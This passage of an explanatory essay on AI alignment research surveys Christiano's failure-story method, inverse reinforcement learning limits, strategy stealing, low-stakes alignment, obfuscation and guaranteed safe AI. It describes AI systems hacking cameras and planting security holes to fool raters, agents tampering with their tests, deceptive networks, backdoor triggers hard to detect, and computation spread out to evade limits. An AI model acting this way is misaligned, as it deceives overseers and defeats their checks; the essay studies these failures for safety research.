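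Christiano then makes the story more specific by supposing that the developers want a design for a new computing cluster. The system changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody recognises. It also sends a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano sees nothing in these events that contradicts what he knows, so he counts the story as plausible and human feedback fails the test. He thought this kind of failure was fairly likely eventually but far from certain, which is enough under his method.

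People can't fully describe a plan that no person could understand. One reader got around this by replacing the people with dim goblins, who train an AI, as smart as an average human, to assemble furniture. The goblins lose track of anything that goes out of sight, and they rate each video by how much finished furniture it shows. The AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and turns the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic, and they keep restocking the office.

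Part of Christiano's story has since happened on a small scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* describes agents that tampered with their tests, interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. But people could see what those agents had done, so these cases don't confirm the part about plans beyond human understanding.

### Knowledge that assistants cannot reach

One remedy is to give the human raters AI assistants that can point out consequences the raters missed. In iterated amplification, people and their assistants train a slightly stronger assistant, then use that one to help train the next. The aim is for the judges to keep up with the system they are judging.

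This should work for knowledge that builds up in steps. Suppose a system starts with some facts and derives new ones by rules of inference. Anyone who can see everything it derived in the first n − 1 steps has a much better chance of checking step n.

Christiano's second failure story is about knowledge that doesn't build up this way. He told Filan that nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by breaking the question into simpler ones; somebody has to go and look. A network absorbs many such facts during training. Suppose it learns a model of physics by fitting huge amounts of video, and the model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. Training found this model through a search far bigger than any the finished network can carry out, and the search's intermediate results are too complex and numerous for the network to store. The developers therefore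 cannot divide the work into pieces that an assistant could do.

Off-screen predictions are valuable and have no close substitute, so a developer who refuses to use the model ends up with an uncompetitive system. A developer who uses it faces the hacked cameras again, because the chosen plan may depend on computers out of view, and the assistants don't let people see what the model predicts about those computers. This story relies on the requirement that a method be competitive, since otherwise the developer could discard the model.

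### A world made of atoms

Imitative generalisation, the third example, tries to solve this problem. Ordinary training accepts any model that predicts the data, even one that nobody can understand. Imitative generalisation considers only models that people can understand, perhaps with the help of assistants, and looks for one that seems plausible to them and lets them predict the same data, such as the next pixel of a video. The hope is that they can then use this model to tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

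Christiano imagined an AI system that learns an extremely low-level model of the world, in terms of something like atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of, and it can easily read the video data directly off the simulation. A human-readable model that predicts the video equally well must include all the facts about atoms, but it doesn't need any facts about which atoms make up a person or a camera.

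The search penalizes a model for those extra facts. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, meaning its plausibility before anyone looks at the data. A dictionary linking atoms to people might take 1,000 bits. Adding it would divide the prior probability by 2^1000 without making any prediction more accurate, so the search leaves it out. The resulting model predicts every pixel, but people can't use it to check whether the camera is showing the truth. Much the same happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a search sacrifices every attribute that its proxy leaves out.

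Christiano then found the story inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. He repaired the story. The system must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts that are lower-level than people's, or simpler but alien to them, and the dictionary would again be missing. He concluded that this could probably happen and went back to improving the algorithm.

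The contradiction ruled out one detail of the story, the complete simulation, but the failure did not depend on it. So a critic who finds a flaw in a failure story has to check whether the same failure can happen without the flawed part.

Many people find these stories too strange to be useful, since no real network would simulate physics atom by atom. Christiano agreed that real networks will be messier, but expected their computation to include steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He knew of no alignment method that works because a network is complicated, so he doubted that a method that fails when the computation is simple would succeed when it is complex. He did rule out stories in which the model is too weak, such as one that cannot speak a language or lacks a rough understanding of what people want. His defence of simple examples is reasonable, but it rests on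 his survey of existing methods, and someone could still invent one that takes advantage of complexity.

### A story that fits every algorithm

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but doubted that he could use it himself. One story seemed to him to defeat every algorithm:

1. Developers use algorithm A to train model M to do task X.
2. They fail to consider circumstance C.
3. M learns a heuristic H, a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
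4. C then happens in the real world, and so does the failure.

Shah didn't claim that this was likely, or that he could usually say what C and H were. If he could think of them, so could the developers. But developers can never consider everything, so some suitable C and H ought to exist, and that seemed to be all Christiano required.

Christiano replied that he starts from roughly this point. An even shorter story, that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened, also fits every algorithm. He sees the rest of the search as a way to find out whether that trivial story is plausible, which requires a plausible way to fill in all the details. He would therefore ask what about H and C leads the system to kill people.

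He usually starts by describing the kind of model that training produced, which must behave well on the training data and still plausibly kill people in a new situation. He then tests the story by looking for another model that does even better on the training data, or that training would find more easily. If there is one, training would probably have produced it instead, and the story fails.

Filling in every detail of a failure story would mean specifying the whole network, perhaps a billion parameters, which would take too long. Christiano instead allows himself to ask for more detail on any point, but only a bounded number of times, and accepts the story if it is still plausible afterward. He also accepts a general argument that the missing details exist, for example that a large enough network could certainly compute a given quantity.

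This deals with Shah's story in its bare form, because Shah cannot answer the first request for detail. But it doesn't define plausibility, because a story is plausible if its details are plausible, and those have details of their own. The limit on rounds stops the regress, but Christiano didn't say how many rounds to allow or how to choose which points to question. Two careful researchers could question different parts of the same story and reach opposite verdicts. Christiano agreed that the method involves discretion, and Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

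Other general stories are easier to examine than Shah's. A commenter called Ofer proposed one against every competitive method that trains helper models along the way. In this story, no available model is both useful enough to help make other models safe and simple enough for researchers to check without another helper. At some point, then, the researchers train a misaligned helper and have no way to detect it. Like Shah's story, this one applies to a whole class of methods, but here a defender knows to look for a model that meets both conditions.

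### How much is left to judgement

Shah also asked how Christiano knows when a story is good enough to make him change the algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. Under this rule, a critic needs only a coherent story, which stands unless a defender finds a contradiction in it.

The history of iterated amplification suggests that the rule was harder to apply than it sounds. Around 2016, people objected that the method might not be able to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah thought that Christiano's later story about off-screen knowledge was mostly the same objection, put more clearly and generally. Yet until mid-2017, Christiano thought that something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, he had decided that it needed fundamentally new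 ingredients.

He gave several reasons for the delay. He had hoped that the learning itself could happen inside the amplification process, he was less clear then about what safety required, and he had moved to applied work. He also thought that he had nearly always been able to tell some story about how the method might fail, but that there was no clear line between changing an algorithm a great deal and replacing it. So even though he had devised the standard, he knew of an objection for a year or more without treating it as decisive.

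Ben Pace, who later reviewed the essay, counted three of its standards as judgement calls: when a failure story is plausible, when an algorithm is precise enough, and when it is doomed enough to abandon.

Theorists who study ordinary algorithms also begin with vague hard cases. They might imagine a graph made of two dense clusters joined by only two edges, and tell a rough story about why an algorithm would be slow on it. If anyone doubts the story, the theorists can write down every vertex and edge. Christiano conceded that nobody can specify a story about the world that completely, so algorithm theorists have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He regarded this as mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph, and he can specify some of his own stories very exactly. For example, if a network reasons by deduction, he may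 be able to give its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

Discretion over what counts as plausible matters more when a researcher reports finding no failure story than when they report finding one. Other people can read a failure story, question it and add detail, so they can check it at least roughly. A report that nobody could find one is much harder to check, because it depends on who looked, how long they looked, and what they were willing to call plausible.

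### Five standards of caution

A commenter on the essay placed Christiano's standard on a scale of five.

| Standard | When its users are satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | They can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical-case | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | They have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure |
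| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | They also have an argument that the method won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard and the better ones to reach the typical-case standard. The commenter thought MIRI was calling for a security mindset. A security-mindset argument must also have premises free of value-laden concepts, so an argument that a system is safe because it is "helpful" would not qualify.

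The commenter saw that the middle of the scale depends on what "plausible" means. The worst-case standard turns into ordinary paranoia if almost any story counts, and moves back towards the typical-case standard if only realistic stories do. For example, someone who thinks the hacked-camera outcome is possible but unlikely in the next few years could approve human feedback on the typical-case standard and reject it on the worst-case one.

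Christiano answered that he didn't see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, and that there was no need for a firm line between them. As research goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become less likely, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. He saw the security mindset as the same kind of work with a later stopping point. After failing for a while to find a failure story, researchers can ask why stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. The further they go, the more he expected experiments to replace theory.

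This works as advice for someone choosing what to do next, because the ranking of stories by plausibility can be fairly clear even if the cut-off isn't. It helps less with deciding whether a particular method is ready to use, because that decision needs a cut-off.

### Attacking one world at a time

Other commenters recognised the procedure as a relative of methods that computer scientists use to write and check programs automatically. Christiano wants to show that some training method is safe in every plausible world. In logical notation, with x for a method, y for a world and P(x, y) for "x is safe in y", the claim is

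∃x ∀y P(x, y),

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y) holds". Claims of this form are difficult because each x has to face every y. Counterexample-guided search avoids handling both at once:

1. Choose any x, and start an empty list Y.
2. Look for a y on which x fails. If there is none, x is the answer. Otherwise, add y to Y.
3. Find a new x that works for everything in Y, and return to step 2.

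For example, suppose a computer has to find a program that outputs the larger of two numbers, a and b. It first tries "output a", which fails on the pair (1, 2), so it adds that pair to its list. It then tries "output b", which gets (1, 2) right but fails on (2, 1), so it adds that pair too. The next program has to get both pairs right, so the computer tries "output a if a is at least b, otherwise output b". This program is correct for every pair, so the search ends after two counterexamples, although there are infinitely many pairs of numbers.

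In Christiano's version, the programs are training methods and the pairs are failure stories. He described his research to Filan in similar terms, as a library of candidate objectives and an inventory of hard cases, with the aim of finding something that works in all of them. The search can end when step 2 finds no counterexample or when step 3 finds no x that handles everything already in Y, and these outcomes match his two acceptable end states. The second outcome is also conclusive, because anything that worked in all worlds would have worked in the short list already in Y.

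Christiano's procedure lacks several things that the computer's has. A computer checking a program can often prove that no counterexample exists, whereas Christiano stops when people can't think of one. The computer also has a definite range of inputs and a test for whether the output is right, but Christiano has no definite set of plausible worlds and no agreed test for P, so people have to judge both whether a world belongs in the set and whether a method is safe in it. And if there are only finitely many programs to try, the computer must eventually finish, because each round eliminates at least one of them, while nothing guarantees that a search through training methods will finish.

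One reader thought Christiano had overstated the advantages of working with stories. Finding a single failure may be quick, but success means ruling out all of them, which seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that current proposals are so far from ruling out every failure that researchers can make fast progress for some time just by finding ways they fail. Once researchers can no longer think of a failure, they start looking for a reason why none is possible. He suspected that by then they would have an algorithm of the right basic shape. His reply is convincing about the early rounds, since his three examples show stories exposing real weaknesses. It gives less reason to trust the last round, in which a proposal passes because its critics can't think of another failure.

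### Refuting a story is not a guarantee

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski warned against concluding too much from refuting a failure story. He was writing about inner alignment, which concerns the goals a system acquires during training. Training searches a huge range of possible networks for one with a high score. Some networks in that range may run their own searches in pursuit of goals nobody intended, and some of these would also score highly, so training might produce one.

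Earlier work illustrated this risk with an analogy to evolution and with stories about how deception might develop during training. Demski found that people were attacking these illustrations. One researcher had a plan to disrupt the developmental story by giving a system at least roughly cooperative or cautious goals early in training. Somebody else thought the danger did not apply to networks that only predict text, because the evolutionary analogy doesn't fit them. For Demski, the core problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out deceptive networks, or that reliably connects the goal a network learns to the objective used in training, and refuting a story doesn't supply that argument.

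He gave a good example of how a failure can return after a story has been blocked. Developers might limit how much computing a model can do at each step, hoping to leave no room for scheming. But if a treacherous act requires one long calculation, such as working out a password, and can happen at any time, a system that controls traffic for years could do a little of the calculation at each step.

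A commenter disagreed with Demski about what this implies. The commenter thought that a training process that removes the conditions behind every known argument for expecting a bad goal would be significant progress on the core problem, even if it isn't enough for confidence. Demski conceded that his final document should probably argue less about what "the main point" was. Both could be right, since a developer who has answered the known arguments has less reason to expect a failure but still can't rule one out.

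A guarantee can also leave room for failure stories, even when its proof is correct, because the failure can come through something the proof doesn't cover. Demski discusses an algorithm that keeps, say, 100 different models, makes a prediction only if they all agree, and otherwise asks a person for help. If at least one model is harmless and always right, a harmful model can't control the predictions, but by disagreeing it can still control when the system asks for help. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks for help just as it needs to swerve.

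### Whether misalignment is the default

How reassuring it is to refute a failure story depends partly on what one expected beforehand. In the first version of his essay, Christiano called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable whatever experiments reveal about neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. The usual reason given is that a capable system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding correction. Yudkowsky worried that newcomers would think such a failure required unusual extra code. He argued that nobody could yet describe a system that avoids the problem concretely enough for an ordinary programmer to start building it.

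Christiano changed the wording because two people had found it confusing, but he stood by the idea. He compared egregious misalignment to opening a malicious compressed file and having the computer start sending every keystroke to a stranger. Software will do this unless programmers take extensive precautions. It is still a strange and extreme failure, and good code should be able to prevent it no matter how compression turns out to work. He thinks few failures are so clearly different from what people want that people can hope to avoid them even in the worst case.

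He also argued against Yudkowsky that even if optimising for almost anything leads to catastrophe, it doesn't follow that people's actual attempts to build useful AI will. Another commenter made the same point with bridges. Most possible designs would fall down at once, but the bridges people build rarely do. Somebody replied that the comparison depends on people being able to design a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Counting possible designs is indeed not enough to establish a probability, just as the existence of Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies doesn't show that training will produce one. But as the reply shows, the good record of bridges is no evidence about AI.

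The same disagreement continues over more recent arguments. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky has not shown it to be more than 98% likely.

Christiano's method mostly doesn't depend on how likely failure is, because a failure story only has to be plausible, not probable. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that the hacked-camera story rules out human feedback while disagreeing about how often it would happen. The likelihood of failure matters more when no one can find another failure story. Someone who thinks failure is the default will then want a positive argument for safety, while someone who thinks it is an avoidable mistake may be satisfied by a long search that found nothing.

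Christiano is optimistic about the project partly because he feels that this failure can be prevented. He said he would feel differently about a bridge that had to stay up even in the worst case, and would ask why that should be possible. Any bridge will fall under a heavy enough load, so engineers design for a stated maximum. A worst-case standard for AI needs a similar limit on what the worst case can include.

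## Deciding what an alignment algorithm may assume about the world

Christiano's search for failure stories allows him to add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. Each assumption makes alignment easier to solve, but the solution is worth less if the assumption is false. Anyone stating an alignment problem therefore has to ask what an assumption excludes, how people could test it, and whether the AI system itself could make it false. Engineers who set a maximum load for a bridge make a similar assumption about traffic, which they can check against records of lorry weights and enforce with a sign. They can mostly ignore the third question, because drivers don't look for weak bridges to cross.

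### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system learns what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the system cannot do this without also making assumptions about those people.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy π specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to work out p and R from π. More data cannot help, because the observer already knows the whole policy perfectly.

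Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore the reward and always output π.

Suppose a man smokes whenever he gets the chance. At least three simple accounts fit everything he does.

| Account | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
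| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards are |

An AI system that believed the first account would bring him cigarettes, and one that believed the second would take them away. According to the third, nothing the system did would matter to him. Many people would prefer a fourth account, in which he wants to quit but is addicted. The same construction works for any policy. One account assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner produces the opposite account.

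Asking the man what he wants doesn't avoid this problem, because his answers are part of his policy. Treating them as sincere and well informed already assumes something about his planner.

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

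1. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour yields π when a computer runs p on R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant a.
2. A short piece of code turns π into any of the three accounts in the table. So the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus a small constant b.
3. Each of the three accounts is therefore at most a + b more complex than any other pair that fits.

No explanation of the man's behaviour can be much simpler than the three crude ones, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out. Nor does it help much in distinguishing a person's preferences from their opposite. If the true account is a planner p with reward R, then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, where −p responds to any reward as p would to its negative. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the two accounts are about equally complex.

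Whether a gap counts as small depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true account has a one-character description, and the result would fail in that language. Even a small gap can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a gap of 10 bits makes the shorter account about a thousand times as probable as the longer one, and the shorter account may not be the true one.

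Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any reasonable account of a person's preferences is far more complex than the crude ones. They cite an experiment in which digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds. The claim about complexity is plausible, but the problem of opposite preferences doesn't depend on it.

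People nevertheless judge each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, the idea that people make mistakes at random but are more likely to choose better actions. This is too strong because it treats any consistent mistake as a preference, so the smoker would be taken to love cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a weaker assumption that still excludes the crude accounts.

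Christiano's narrower aim avoids part of this difficulty, because a system can report that somebody has hacked a camera without knowing everything its users want. His method still needs assumptions, but many are about the world, so evidence can bear on them.

### Strategy stealing

One such assumption concerns competition between unaligned AI systems and people who have aligned AI. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain flexible influence over the distant future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. If people with aligned AI start with half of the world's computers, land and minerals, they should end up with about half of this influence, or about 99% if they start with 99%.

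The assumption rules out every scenario in which people have aligned AI and still lose out. It doesn't rule out the hacked-camera scenario, because the system there isn't aligned.

The assumption is probably false as a description of the world. Developers find it easier to build AI for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, and groups coordinate more easily around simple goals. An AI system that needs no food could gain from causing a famine, a strategy that people cannot copy. It could also threaten to destroy things that people value but it does not. Christiano himself added a case in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

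Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought the word "assumption" was misleading because Christiano seemed to be proposing the goal of making strategy stealing hold. Dai argued that this goal makes sense only if it is not too hard to achieve and would get people most of what they want. Otherwise, they might do better to persuade governments to prevent unaligned AI altogether. Christiano replied that he did mean an assumption, for use in arguments of the form "if strategy stealing holds, this AI leads to an acceptable outcome". He agreed that the research goal needed its own name.

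Dai's more serious objection was that safety and competitiveness conflict. A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, respects its user's wishes even when the user is making a mistake. An unaligned competitor can exploit those mistakes, and may use strategies too subtle for the user to understand, let alone copy. Dai concluded that assuming successful strategy stealing by default was unjustified.

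Christiano answered that he had broad wishes in mind, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays described much narrower ones, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. "Short-term preferences" seemed to Dai to mean something narrow when Christiano argued for safety and something broad when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow examples described one step of training, and that the finished system would act on what its users would want after reflection. Another participant listed six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long". Christiano said he meant two of them, how far into the future the preference extends and whether it concerns the next action or a lasting goal. An assumption that sounds like a single claim about the world can therefore depend on a term that is not yet defined.

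Researchers can't test the strategy-stealing assumption directly until the distant future, but they can test parts of it sooner, for example by measuring whether aligned systems fall further behind on tasks whose results are hard to check. An unaligned AI could make the assumption false by finding a strategy that works for it but not for people.

### Low-stakes decisions

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano instead assumes that the situation is low-stakes, to isolate one part of the problem. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. What matters is its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

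He also gives a formal version. An AI system makes T decisions, and y_t is its output at step t. U_t(y) is the value people can expect if the system outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. The number ρ is the largest difference that any single output can make to this value, and k is the delay, in steps, before training catches up with new data. The goal is to lose no more than some fixed multiple of

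ρk√T

compared with an aligned system. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, this expression equals 1,000 for 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. For a million decisions it equals 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, so the average loss shrinks the longer the system runs. But if one decision could destroy everything people value, ρ would be at least as large as everything they could lose, and the limit would promise nothing.

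The definition of U_t lets Christiano break the total loss into separate decisions. If y\*_t is what an aligned system would have output at step t, then

total loss = the sum over all steps of U_t(y\*_t) − U_t(y_t).

This works because U_t(y_t) already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, so it equals U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}), and the middle terms of the sum cancel. An objective that scored each decision correctly would therefore capture everything that matters. If the training problem is convex, meaning it has a simple enough shape, a theorem guarantees that the total stays within the required limit. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold, partly because any good alignment method already requires showing that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

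The low-stakes assumption excludes sudden catastrophes. It also weakens Rohin Shah's story about a circumstance that developers never considered, because when the model fails in that circumstance, the developers add the new cases to the training data, and the harm done in the meantime is small. The remaining problem is finding a good objective.

A low-stakes setting can still be frightening. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the individual steps, things can get steadily worse without any single decision mattering much. One reader later wrote that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. This seems premature because AI agents still tamper with the tests that check their work, and a score they can raise by tampering is a bad objective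 even when each run matters little.

Developers can test this assumption more easily than the strategy-stealing assumption. They can measure how long retraining takes and use what the system has access to to estimate the most harm one output could do. The assumption is more likely to hold for a program that suggests replies to emails than for one that controls a chemical plant.

But the AI's own actions can also change whether an assumption about the world holds. Christiano's assumption requires that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt training or seize resources, and this becomes harder to guarantee as they gain abilities and access. U_t is calculated as if the system behaves well afterwards, so a step that only gives it more power counts as almost harmless under the formal measure, even though the step makes later decisions more dangerous. An estimate of ρ made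 before deployment can therefore become outdated even if no decision looked harmful.

### A low risk of misprediction

A commenter on Christiano's methodology essay wanted to add more modest assumptions. The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which help people keep control by limiting the agent's abilities in specific ways. The agent chooses its actions using a model that predicts what its cameras will show.

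In the failure story, some plan would alter the agent's own computer and remove the interlocks. The model wrongly predicts that this plan will leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan, so the agent carries it out. The commenter accepts that this could happen but assumes that the risk is very low. Simulations and experiments on trained models could support that assumption.

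Assuming that a model rarely makes mistakes does not rule out the failure in Christiano's hacked-camera story, because the model in that story correctly predicts that the cameras will show a convincing fiction.

Testing also has to account for the agent's search. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous but, because of a misprediction, looks better than any honest plan. A test on a thousand random plans would almost certainly find none of these. An agent that compares ten million plans would come across about ten and choose one of them because it looked best. Random tests miss these plans for the same reason they miss the spike in Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxy. So researchers would have to test the model on the plans a strong search selects, and repeat the tests whenever the search gets stronger.

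### The obfuscation obstacle

If testing behaviour can miss rare failures, developers might look inside the network instead. That approach also assumes something, namely that they can learn how the finished network works by examining it.

A program could behave well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit password, in which case it does something terrible. The program stores the password only in a scrambled form, which it can check inputs against but nobody can unscramble. Trying a billion passwords a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly not find the right one. Someone who reads the code can still see that it checks for a password and what it does when it finds one. But if the programmer can rewrite the code so that it reveals only its outputs for the inputs people try, reading it is no more informative than testing it.

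Most cryptographers believe that such rewriting is possible, according to a researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. The researcher describes an obfuscated program as one from which no efficient observer can learn anything beyond its input–output behaviour. The usual definition of this method, indistinguishability obfuscation, is weaker. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The worry also has support that does not depend on the stronger description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites work on hidden triggers in AI models that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

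No method of inspecting finished weights can work in the worst case unless the problem statement excludes obfuscated networks or allows the inspector something besides the weights. This does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

The ARC proposal takes the second course. Its inspector watches training and records each new structure as it appears in the weights. The records are meant to improve estimates of how often the model would fail catastrophically, including on inputs nobody has sampled. The hope is that a record of training will help in the same way as seeing a program before its author obfuscated it, which removes the need to undo the obfuscation.

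This changes the allowed input in the problem statement from a network to a network together with its training history. The change matters in practice because a company that downloads a finished model does not have that history. It also adds the assumption that the inspector can recognise structure when it appears. The ARC researcher admits that this part of the plan is half-baked and that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. Continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

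ARC also has to decide what to assume about the data. A network's weights can't show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. The ARC researcher accepts samples as evidence about the world but not about the model, because training has pushed the model's parameters hard towards looking good to people, and possibly towards fooling them. Nothing has shaped the natural world in this way.

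The distinction makes sense for rainfall or the frequency of homework questions. It gets weaker when the inputs come from people trying to break the system, or from other AI systems. A model can also change its own inputs, since its answers today affect what people ask tomorrow. Measurements from before deployment could then be a poor guide to the inputs it gets afterwards.

### Guaranteed safe AI

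Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to write all such assumptions down. They describe a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which has these parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

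One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model only has to cover the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. For a household robot, the specification requires that no human come to harm, and the world model has to cover many kinds of home.

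Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, unlike the reward functions that developers usually maximise. Once the system has satisfied it, further optimisation gains nothing, which removes some of the optimisation pressure. They accept that Goodhart's law still applies, and that a specification may need to be very accurate when the system it governs plans well.

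They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with the assumptions left implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people check against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
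| 5 | None, because the system must meet its specification in every possible world |

The levels run from 0, where developers make assumptions without stating them, to 5, where they make none. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a designer might reach level 5 for a sensor, but not for anything that depends on how society behaves. Different parts of one system can be at different levels.

Critics object that a proof is about a mathematical model, and that models of the physical world are only rough approximations. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the proposal itself. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Human behaviour is even harder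 to model, because an accurate model of it would itself be a general AI system, and probably one that nobody could read.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction, and giving a proof that covers the whole set. This assumption is weaker and easier to defend, but the set has to be chosen well. If it includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, it may be possible to prove a car safe only if the car stays parked.

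They have three replies to the general objection. One is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million. Someone still has to find ε, and the AI's choices can affect it, because a system that explores unusual plans may reach situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the assumptions while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, the monitors hand control to a simpler backup when the assumptions are about to fail.

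Another, less convincing reply is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could not do if accurate world models were impossible. But the AI's model may be in a form that nobody can read, and the AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose.

Their best reply is that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them depend on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit so that people can check them. The critics can accept this and still say that "guaranteed" is too strong a word for a conclusion based on an approximation. Approximate models can still be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later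 cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without modelling every atom of a bridge, but they were also able to learn from many collapses.

The verifier looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple guarantees about software took highly specialised labour. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. That makes it easier to prove that a system is safe in a given world model, but such a proof does not show that the model matches the world.

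### Too few assumptions or too many

The commenter with the interlocks thinks alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions, and blames a habit from machine learning. Researchers who train a network to approximate an unknown function try to assume nothing about that function. For an agent, this function is the behaviour of its surroundings, so the habit stops researchers from assuming even that a strong oversight body exists. Without that assumption, they cannot study how an agent's design could make the body's work easier.

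Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports making some assumptions, since a method that assumes nothing about people cannot learn what they want. Christiano's case for working on low-stakes alignment first also supports this. He argues that solving the easier problem is progress, and that a researcher who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem too.

Others think that researchers assume too much. Dai objected to treating strategy stealing as a default when nobody had described how people would do it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay took for granted techniques for avoiding misalignment that do not exist yet. The best argument for this side is that the usual ways of catching a bad assumption may not work here. Engineers learned from bridges that fell, but we may not get a second attempt after an AI system takes control of its own training. Past records are also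 a weaker guide than usual because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, using powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent.

The two sides are partly talking about different uses of an assumption. A false assumption in a research problem wastes some work at worst, as long as everyone remembers it, but one in an argument for deploying a system can lead to deaths. A laboratory can reasonably assume that no single decision matters much while it develops a training method. Before a company uses a system trained that way to run a power grid, it should have to show how much damage one decision could do there, and check again each time the system gains access to something new.

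## Choosing a definition that holds under optimisation

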